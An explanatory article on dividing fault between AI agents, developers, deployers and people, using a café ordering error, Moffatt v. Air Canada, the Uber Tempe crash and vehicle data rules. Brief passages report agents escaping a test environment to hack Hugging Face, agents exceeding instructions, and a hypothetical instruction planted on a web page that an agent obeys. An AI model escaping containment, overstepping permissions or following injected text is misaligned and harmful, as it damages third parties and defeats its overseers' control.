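# Assigning fault when an AI agent and a person both contribute to harm

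## The parties, and the difference between cause, fault and liability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code, buying goods or steering a car. When an agent's actions end in an injury or a loss, people have usually contributed too, by building the agent, giving it access to a payment account or a public road, or typing the instruction. Often somebody also had the job of watching it. Assigning fault means working out which of these people and companies fell short of the conduct that the law or their profession expects, and how much responsibility each should carry. Courts have long done this for car crashes, and American lawyers call the rule that divides the damages comparative negligence. How that rule will work for AI agents is still largely unsettled. Part of the difficulty is that "blame" can mean causing a loss, being at fault for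 it or having to pay for it, and one of these can be true of a party without the others.

### A purchasing error

In a hypothetical case, a company that runs forty cafés uses an AI agent to buy supplies. A clerk types, "Get 100 filter cartridges from the usual supplier." The supplier sells cartridges in packs of ten. The clerk means 100 cartridges, but the agent orders 100 packs. The company's settings require a manager to approve any order above $5,000, so a request appears on the manager's screen showing 100 packs, 1,000 units and a total of $40,000. The manager has approved about thirty requests that week and clicks "approve" without reading this one. The supplier ships the goods and refuses returns. The company can neither use nor resell the extra 900 cartridges before they expire, so at $40 each it loses $36,000.

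This is an incident, meaning an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The clerk's wording, the supplier's practice of selling cartridges in packs of ten, the agent's reading of the request, and the approval all helped cause it. If any one of these had been different, the loss probably wouldn't have happened. Each is a contributing factor, meaning an act, omission or condition that helped to bring the incident about, whether or not anyone was at fault for it. For example, nobody would call selling cartridges in packs of ten wrongful, but it is still a contributing factor.

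Fault is a narrower matter. It means a failure to meet the standard of conduct that the law or a profession expects. The manager is the obvious candidate here, because a correct order would have cost $4,000 and needed no approval, so the request itself was a sign that something was wrong. The software firm and the company may also be at fault. Perhaps the firm should have built an agent that asks "cartridges or packs?" before it spends $40,000, and perhaps the company sends its managers more requests than anyone could read. Whether the clerk was at fault is harder to say. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from Interface on agents and liability, leaves open the general question of whether the user should have taken more care over the instruction or the developer should have taken more care that the agent could interpret an ambiguous one.

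Someone can also be at fault without having caused the harm. Suppose the company had forgotten to close a former employee's account on the purchasing system. That is careless, and an investigator may well want to record it, but it has nothing to do with the cartridges.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate or otherwise put the harm right, and it has its own rules. The supplier can most likely demand its $40,000 from the café company no matter who was careless, because the company's own system placed the order and its own manager approved it. The company might then turn to the software firm and find that their contract caps what the firm must pay at a year's fees. In that case the firm could deserve a large part of the blame but pay very little. The manager, who looks most at fault, will probably pay nothing, because employers seldom recover such sums from staff and are generally the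 ones liable when an employee's carelessness at work hurts an outsider.

A party can be liable without being at fault. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took every reasonable care. Interface describes strict liability as usually reserved for abnormally dangerous activities. Buying filter cartridges is not abnormally dangerous, so a claim in the café case would have to rest on a contract or on negligence, the legal term for failing to take reasonable care.

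### Who the parties are, and what each controls

Fault depends heavily on control, since it makes little sense to fault people for something they could not have prevented. An assessor may have to consider the following parties.

| Party | In the purchasing case | What this party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds the AI model or the product around it | The software firm that sells the purchasing agent, and the AI company whose model runs inside it | The model's training, the product's built-in instructions, how the agent handles an unclear request, whether it asks for confirmation |
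| Deployer: puts the system to work and sets its permissions | The café company | Which accounts and systems the agent can reach, spending limits, approval thresholds, the supervisor's workload |
| Supervisor: watches the system and steps in | The manager | Whether to approve, question or stop an action |
| User: gives the agent its task | The clerk | The wording of the task and the information that comes with it |
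| Injured person: suffers the harm | The café company again | Often nothing, sometimes a precaution of their own |
| Outside attacker: interferes on purpose | Nobody, in this version | The interference itself, such as a false instruction planted on a web page that the agent reads |

One party can fill several rows. The café company is both the deployer and the injured party, so its own conduct will count against it when someone assigns percentages of fault. One row can also include several companies. The commentator Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, calls the word "developer" too imprecise for the whole analysis. A model maker, an application company, a systems integrator and the business customer may each do some of the development, and each may control a different link in the chain.

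Brinsa gives an example in which nobody does anything dramatic. A user asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint but wants only a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set the workflow to send messages without confirmation. If the agent then discloses private information, the user's request explains very little of the harm, which came from the combination of request, permissions and product design.

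Interface calls this the "many hands" problem. With so many contributors, an injured person may struggle to prove that any one of them made the difference. The brief adds that deployers often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they had less bargaining power than their suppliers. That complaint is about liability rather than fault, since a business can sign away its right to recover money from a developer without changing who was careless.

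An attacker's wrongdoing does not necessarily clear anyone else. If a stranger had planted an instruction on the supplier's page for purchasing agents to multiply every order by ten, the stranger would have acted wrongly and would be very hard to find. The assessor would still need to know why the agent obeyed text on a web page and why the manager approved the resulting order.

### Why the agent holds no share of fault

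The table has no row for the agent. The agent's misreading is one of the causes, and might be the largest, but under current law the agent bears no share of the fault.

The practical reason is that the agent has no assets or insurance, and a court can't order it to pay. If an assessor gave it 40 percent of the fault for the cartridges, and each party paid only for its own share, the injured party would have to absorb $14,400 of the $36,000. Worse, the companies that built the agent and set its permissions would owe less the more independently it had behaved. They would have a reason to build agents that act alone and to describe them that way.

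Air Canada came close to making that argument. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on the same website that said no one could claim after travelling. Moffatt paid full fare, applied within a week and got no refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

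British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and it counted the chatbot among them. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", a much-repeated phrase that was his and not the airline's. He called the argument "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

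He then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, the statement was misleading, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site, in effect saying the customer was partly to blame. Rivers rejected this too, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more trustworthy than another, and he saw no explanation of why they should have to check. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

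The reasoning is clear, but the case supports only limited conclusions. It was a small claim, which Rivers decided on written submissions. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used or produce the contract terms it relied on. Rivers therefore did not have to consider why the chatbot gave a wrong answer, or whether an outside developer shared the fault. The chatbot also only supplied information and did not spend anyone's money.

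California has since addressed this argument in Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and which lawyers often cite by its bill number, AB 316. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not plead that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability (whether a reasonable person would have anticipated this type of harm), and may point to the "comparative fault of any other person or entity".

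If the café company sued the software firm in California, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the quantity on its own, but it could say that the manager approved a $40,000 order without reading it. The law firm Baker Botts reads AB 316 as covering the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that deploys it, even if the deployer could see little of how the model worked. Baker Botts also stresses that AB 316 does not create strict liability, so the plaintiff still has to prove the case.

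The section may not change much. Baker Botts thinks the defence was always legally questionable and that courts would probably have rejected it anyway. Defendants can no longer argue that the agent did it by itself, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable because no reasonable designer would have expected an agent to do this. These arguments can sound alike, and because agents are hard to predict, the same evidence will sometimes support both. Courts will have to distinguish them case by case. A defendant might also try to blame the software by calling it an "entity" under the phrase "person or entity", but this seems unlikely to succeed because it would bring back the defence that the section removes.

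### Whether to treat the agent as an actor

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has taken a similar position. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson compared an agent to any other tool, saying that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He said companies had sometimes claimed that a system slipped out of human control, but the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. He wanted to use existing law before asking for new law. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, he also suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when they instruct agents in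 cybersecurity tests that result in hacks.

These were spoken remarks, and Brinsa, who broadly welcomes them, points out that no rule, statute or court decision backs them. They matter mainly because Ferguson is in a position to act. On 30 September the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as the Associated Press reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October.

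Ferguson's record also suggests that he would not hold the developer liable in every case. As an FTC commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa, he argued that the provider of a product with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law.

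The comparison with a tool works best when the agent did what somebody told it to do. In the café case, whether it did is in dispute because the clerk's sentence can be read two ways. The companies under investigation have disclosed agents that went beyond their instructions, so the claim about audit trails can't be true of every incident. The legal conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, since Rivers held Air Canada responsible without asking whether the chatbot had followed anyone's instructions.

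There is also a serious case against calling an AI agent a tool, because the word can make misconduct look like a malfunction. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports on what happened at OpenAI. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Imagining a person in the agent's place makes it clear that somebody crossed a line, and at which step.

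The exercise also exposes a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. An employee who did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges. But no human at OpenAI directed or suggested the attack, so perhaps no person had the required intent. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the statute as it stands. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a broader warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anybody being liable under the law as it stands.

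None of this requires giving the agent a share of fault. Ohm agrees that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, and the word he substitutes is "employee", which puts responsibility back on the employer. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who also spoke to Johnson, looks for the missing knowledge among the humans. Kajunju argues that the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had no idea its agents would behave this way, but no company can say that after the second, third or fourth.

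Two proposals in Congress would also close the gap from the developer's side. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so liability would still depend on fault. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care, so an assessor could find a developer liable but not at fault.

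Negligence doesn't require intent, so intent is no obstacle in the café case. Ohm's substitution is useful there too. A human buyer who ordered 1,000 cartridges based on that one sentence, without asking, would strike most people as careless. That is a good reason to examine closely whoever built an agent that doesn't ask. The comparison stops helping when the companies argue like employers. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting outside the job, but the injured person can then still sue the employee. If a company escapes liability by making the same argument about its agent, the injured person has nobody left to sue.

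## Choosing between a safety investigation and a finding of fault

The morning after the cartridges arrive, the café company might want to stop the agent from doing this again, recover some of its $36,000, or decide whether the manager deserves a written warning. These aims call for different inquiries, so the company should choose among them before it interviews anyone.

If the company wants to learn from what happened, it needs a safety investigation, which tries to prevent a recurrence and does not assign blame or liability. The investigator would ask why a manager with thirty requests in a week had stopped reading them, and would care little whether that was excusable. In a claim for compensation, whether it was excusable matters a great deal, because the outcome depends on who failed to take reasonable care. Punishment by an employer, a regulator or a criminal court requires a case against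 a particular person or company, and a criminal court requires the strongest proof.

Evidence that helps a safety investigation can badly hurt the person who gave it when fault is decided. "I approve everything on Friday afternoons" is probably the most useful thing the manager could tell a safety investigator, but also the most damaging to the manager if the software firm's lawyer hears it. A manager who expects that to happen has good reason to keep quiet.

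### How aviation keeps the inquiries apart

Civil aviation assigns the safety investigation and the finding of fault to different people. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, sets the rules for accident investigation in *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty. The annex makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation. Clause 3.1, as quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), reads "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Passengers can still sue and states can still prosecute, but under ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), they must do so in separate proceedings.

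In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in aviation and other transport, including some road crashes. By regulation, its investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", as the board notes at the front of *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its reports contain recommendations and a statement of "probable cause", usually with a list of contributing factors. Probable cause here means the board's view of what caused the accident, not the grounds American police need for an arrest. The statement does not assign legal fault or divide it by percentage.

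Congress has also barred the use of any part of a board report in a civil action for damages over the matters it covers, under title 49, section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code. Courts can apply this strictly. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, Mondaq reports, a federal court in Washington state struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, even though one side argued that it was relying only on factual findings.

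The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applies the ban only to the report containing the board's own determinations. It defines the investigator's "factual accident report" separately, so lawyers can look for the facts there or collect them independently. The wording of section 1154(b) also covers only civil claims for damages, so it gives no protection in a criminal trial.

### The seconds before the Tempe crash

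On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an automated driving system, which is designed to do the whole driving task within set conditions without a human watching the road. Because Uber was still developing the system, an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's data and footage from a camera pointed at Vasquez.

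| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
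| 1.5 | The classification returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and registers an emergency; it suppresses hard braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away |
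| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing its most useful evidence, her steady movement across the road.

The braking rule made things worse. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the system withheld braking for one second without alerting the operator. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision. By then the collision was unavoidable, so the system did not brake hard even to soften the impact.

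Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving, because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

That left Vasquez as the last safeguard. Her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put a phone, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that would have prevented the crash.

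Uber's management had made this safeguard weaker than it needed to be. About five months earlier, the company had cut each car's crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing the operators, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. The self-driving division also had no dedicated safety manager.

### What the board concluded

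The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
- Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails
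- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The board attributed all three of Uber's factors to an inadequate safety culture.

It would be a mistake to turn this list directly into shares of fault. It omits the repeated misclassification and the suppressed braking, although the board discussed both at length and covered them in its 19 findings. It also omits a brick pattern on the central reservation that looked like a footpath, despite signs telling people not to cross there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The board never weighed the causes against each other by share of blame, so the order of the list is also easy to misread. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), for example, reports that the board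 found Vasquez's failure to be "the main cause", which sounds like most of the blame.

The board did not entirely avoid the question of fault. It found that Herzberg's crossing violated Arizona law. In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said that everyone has some responsibility for their own safety, and acknowledged that some people would call this victim-blaming.

### What happened to the operator and to Uber

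Prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, she replied in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She said her office had reviewed the evidence thoroughly, but gave no reasons for the conclusion. She also doubted that the collision video accurately showed what had happened, recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and returned the case to Maricopa County.

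Her decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, ten months after the report, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The article questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to take over instantly. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

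At that hearing, NHPR reports, her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), which ended that claim without a public finding on anyone's share of fault. One person got a criminal record, but the company did not, even though its choices account for three of the five contributing factors. Critics call this pattern a moral crumple zone because the nearest human absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

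The difference may be legally sound. Prosecutors could point to specific things Vasquez did on one night, while Uber's failings came from decisions by many people over months, and it is usually hard to prove a crime from such decisions. Polk didn't explain herself, so nobody outside her office can tell whether this was her reason.

### Just culture

Safety investigators do not decide whether to discipline anyone, so an employer needs another way to decide. Many safety-critical industries use an approach called "just culture", which distinguishes between error, risky behaviour and recklessness.

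An error is something the person did not mean to do, such as pressing the wrong button. The employer supports the person and fixes whatever made the mistake easy. Risky behaviour is a shortcut that has come to seem normal, often because colleagues take it too and nothing has gone wrong yet. The employer coaches the person and removes whatever rewards the shortcut. Recklessness is knowingly ignoring a serious risk without a good reason, and it justifies discipline.

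The classification should not depend on how badly things turned out. If the café manager approved all thirty requests that week without reading them, the thirtieth approval was no more careless than the first, even though it cost $36,000. Approving requests unread is probably risky behaviour, and warning one manager won't do much to stop it if the others work the same way. It would be closer to recklessness if the manager had noticed the $40,000 total, suspected a mistake and approved it anyway.

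Vasquez is a harder case. Uber banned phone use in its test cars, and the NTSB described one of her glances, which lasted 26.5 seconds, as deliberate. That suggests recklessness. But she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Landsberg thought this helped explain why she stopped watching. Other operators also used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, even though it seldom checked. Its policy was to dismiss them, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the rest.

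Even so, looking down towards a phone for a third of the drive seems closer to recklessness, whatever her colleagues did. But the categories were made for judging individuals, so they don't cover a company's decision to remove the second operator or leave the camera footage unwatched.

### Whether no-blame inquiries let companies escape

A common objection is that a no-blame inquiry suits companies, because they explain themselves to engineers instead of a jury, the report stays out of court, and someone junior takes the punishment. Parts of the Tempe case support this. Uber, Volvo and the Arizona Department of Transportation were formal parties to the NTSB's investigation, while Herzberg's family and Vasquez were not. The board could only make recommendations, and it made just one to Uber. The ban on using the board's report in court also hurts injured people, who may have to pay their own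 experts to establish what the board has already found.

A prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability before the NTSB published its report. Eleven of the report's 19 findings concerned Uber's system or management, and only two concerned Vasquez's inattention. Much of the public evidence against Uber comes from this report, which was not meant to assign blame.

Uber also gave the board the results of a simulation in which its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. A defendant would be unlikely to volunteer this, because in a lawsuit it would help to show that Uber could have built a safer system. By the time the board reported, Uber had put a second person back in each car, begun monitoring operators' attention in real time, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Some of these changes followed from Uber's own reviews,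 so they can't all be attributed to the board's investigation.

The objection is strongest when the safety investigation is the only serious inquiry, because the company can then learn from the harm without ever being held responsible for it. The remedy is a separate inquiry into fault that examines the company as closely as the person in the driver's seat.

### The UK's no-blame inspectors

Britain has written this separation into law. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents. Their purpose is to reduce future risks, and establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose". They can demand information, search premises and seize equipment, usually with a warrant. Obstructing them can carry up to two years in prison. Their reports may include findings from which readers could infer blame, but the inspectors may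 not give an opinion on it. This compromise is realistic because a finding that Uber's supervisors rarely checked the cameras would imply blame however neutrally an inspector phrased it.

A different body will handle sanctions such as fines and the suspension of a vehicle's authorisation. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, proposes a "data-sharing firewall" so that this body cannot obtain the inspectors' evidence. The department also wants the inspectors to promote a just culture.

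Section 61 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which sets out the inspectors' purpose, is not yet in force; the published text marks it as "prospective". The department was still asking in its call for evidence what skills inspectors would need and whether anyone should oversee them. According to GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework*, the government planned to consult again, on the drafted rules, in the second half of 2026. It aims to implement the whole Act by 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles*.

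Their remit will also be narrow, covering only incidents involving vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. This excludes cars with only driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. It would probably also exclude a prototype like Uber's. The government had considered a branch to investigate road crashes more generally, but Opperman (2024) confirmed in *Letter from Minister for Roads and Local Transport* that it had cancelled the plan.

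The Act leaves it to later regulations to decide whether injured people will be able to use the inspectors' reports in court. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, supports no-blame investigations but wants their factual findings and reports to be available in civil claims. This seems reasonable, at least for the facts, because disclosing a sensor reading, for example, does not discourage witnesses from talking.

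### When both inquiries run at once

After a serious incident, police and safety investigators may want to interview the same witness on the same day. Section 67 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets inspectors require the police to share evidence and to let inspectors interview a witness first, even if that witness is a suspect. Ministers may make exceptions. Inspectors are less free to share information with the police, because disclosing it without legal authority is an offence.

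The restriction protects suspects as well as the investigation. An inspector can compel people to provide information, so a prosecutor with unrestricted access to the answers could get around the usual protections for suspects. But the Act also lets ministers authorise disclosure and decide what courts may admit. Until they make those rules, a suspect can't know how safe it is to speak openly.

In the Tempe case, the police and the NTSB shared physical and digital evidence without obvious difficulty. The police obtained the streaming records, which the NTSB then used, and NTSB investigators attended the police's night-time visibility test. But the NTSB's no-blame interview with Vasquez neither produced a reliable account nor stayed private. She told the board that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data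 contradicted her, and the board published both her account and the contradiction ten months before prosecutors charged her.

A company investigating its own AI agent can borrow the better parts of these arrangements. It should first preserve the activity log, permission settings and model version, before anyone repairs or updates the agent. The log records the agent's instructions, inputs, reasoning text, tool use, approvals and outputs. The safety and fault inquiries can then use identical copies of this evidence, so neither needs to go first.

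If nobody suspects a crime, the safety investigator should usually interview people first, and should have no part in discipline or compensation. Whoever is assessing fault can then hold separate interviews without seeing the safety investigator's notes. If someone has died or a crime seems likely, the company should preserve the evidence and let the authorities decide who speaks to witnesses. An urgent danger is an exception, and everyone who can act on it should hear about it immediately.

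A private company can't give its staff the protection that a statute gives to official investigations. It can promise not to discipline the manager for an honest mistake, but a court might still order it to hand over the interview notes. The investigator should explain this before asking the manager why nobody read the order.

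## Establishing who was in control, and when

The investigator should check whether the manager had a chance to stop the order before anyone asks the manager why nobody read it. If the agent bought the cartridges first and asked for approval afterwards, the manager's approval hardly matters. A control timeline settles this by setting out what the system did, what each person did, and who could still have changed the outcome at each moment. The entries may be tenths of a second apart for a car, or days apart for a software agent.

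### Building the timeline

The evidence to preserve at the start includes records that outsiders hold. In the café case, the supplier has its own record of the order, and the company's email provider may have the confirmation. Someone should also switch off automatic deletion and calculate a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

The next step is to reconcile the clocks, which rarely agree. Suppose the manager approved the cartridge order 35 seconds before the agent placed it, but the recorded times put the approval 55 seconds after the order. The agent's log uses universal time (UTC) and puts the order at 14:31:10. The approval system uses local time, four hours behind, and puts the manager's click at 10:32:05, or 14:32:05 UTC. Both systems also recorded the approval request reaching the manager's queue, at 14:20:00 in the agent's log and 10:21:30 in the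 approval system. The approval system's clock is therefore 90 seconds ahead of the agent's, which puts the click at 14:30:35 on the agent's clock.

| Corrected time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14:18:02 | The clerk types the request | Agent's log |
| 14:20:00 | The agent asks for approval of 100 packs at $40,000 | Agent's log, approval system |
| 14:30:31 | Someone opens the request on the manager's account | Approval system |
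| 14:30:35 | The same account clicks "approve" | Approval system |
| 14:31:10 | The agent places the order | Agent's log, supplier's records |
| Unknown | The manager reads the quantity, if at all | None |

The investigator then marks every warning, override, approval and handover (the moment control passes between the system and a person). A handover needs two entries, one for when the system gave up control and one for when the person took it, because there may be a gap in which nobody had it. The last row of the table covers what nobody recorded, because leaving it out would make the timeline look more complete than it is.

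### What cars record

Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and throttle readings when a crash triggers it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required these recorders to save five seconds of data, with two readings a second. NHTSA's research found that five seconds often misses critical manoeuvres at junctions or when a car leaves the road. Its *Event Data Recorders* (2026) requires carmakers to move to 20 seconds and ten readings a second, but the change starts in September 2028 and most carmakers have until September 2031 to finish it.

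These readings show what the car did, but not necessarily whether a person or the software was in control. They can also be lost if the crash cuts the electricity, because the recorder holds them in temporary memory and then needs reserve power to save them.

Manufacturer telemetry, the data a car sends to its maker, can be much more detailed, but it has gaps too. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance, explains that Tesla receives crash data only if the car has a mobile signal and its antenna survives. Even then, Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that were missing from Tesla's telemetry.

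UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping systems to record when the system is in control. These systems drive on motorways and similar roads and can tell the driver to take over. In the 2023 text, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) requires the car to log every activation and deactivation and the reason for it, so an investigator can distinguish a driver who pressed the off switch from one who turned the wheel. The car must also log each demand that the driver take over, each emergency manoeuvre, and each time the system suppressed the driver's input. Investigators must be able to identify the software version, and to read the data after a crash even if the main power has failed.

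The timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, which is too coarse to reliably match an event as brief as the suppressed braking in Tempe to video from another camera. The regulation helps by requiring the last 30 seconds of entries to be retrievable together with the event data recorder's readings, so the investigator can measure both back from the same trigger. When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones, so a car that stays on the road after a minor collision will eventually erase its record of the collision.

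Regulation 157 leaves access to the recorded data to national law. In *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA complained about the lack of common rules. The regulation's drafters also had safety monitoring in mind more than lawsuits. Meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, show that the UN working party wanted the data to identify when the system was in control and saw liability as a possible but secondary use.

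In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UNECE's related *DSSAD guidance document* recommends recording continuous readings of the car's movement and sensors around a collision, as well as a list of events. These readings would make it easier to check what the system detected, which a list of when it was switched on or off does not show.

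### Systems that switch off just before impact

A truthful answer to whether the system was active at impact can make a crash form badly misleading. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Counting those cars as human-driven would leave out the system that had been steering and setting the speed all the way to the scene. At 65 mph a car covers about 95 feet in a second, and a driver who has just received control can do very little in that distance.

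The same timelines also contain evidence against the drivers. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA had further data for 11 of the crashes, and no driver in those 11 took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. So the investigator should record the state of the system when the hazard became visible, when a response could last have prevented the crash, and at impact.

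An automated system can also be partly on. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail for its 2024 findings, the driver appeared to have switched off Autopilot's steering by moving the wheel, perhaps without realising, while the cruise control kept running. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later, and quite possibly nobody was steering during that time. A car's timeline therefore needs separate columns for steering, speed and braking.

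### The accelerator in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, where traffic had to turn right. It went straight and crashed into a house. A woman inside died. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system. Data from the car indicated that he overrode the system before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

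Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the system was on. The pedal data doesn't necessarily contradict him, because a driver can override one function without switching off the rest. The NTSB's preliminary account describes the system as both engaged and overridden. It does not state how long before impact he pressed the pedal or whether the software was still steering when the street ended, and both matter. A driver who holds the pedal down for ten seconds has more opportunity to correct a mistake than one who presses it a second before the junction.

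A pedal reading also can't show why the driver pressed the pedal. He told police he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. A deliberate press, a foot on the wrong pedal and the weight of an unconscious driver's leg could all produce a reading of 100 percent. To tell which happened, an investigator would need other evidence, such as medical records, steering movements or footage from inside the car.

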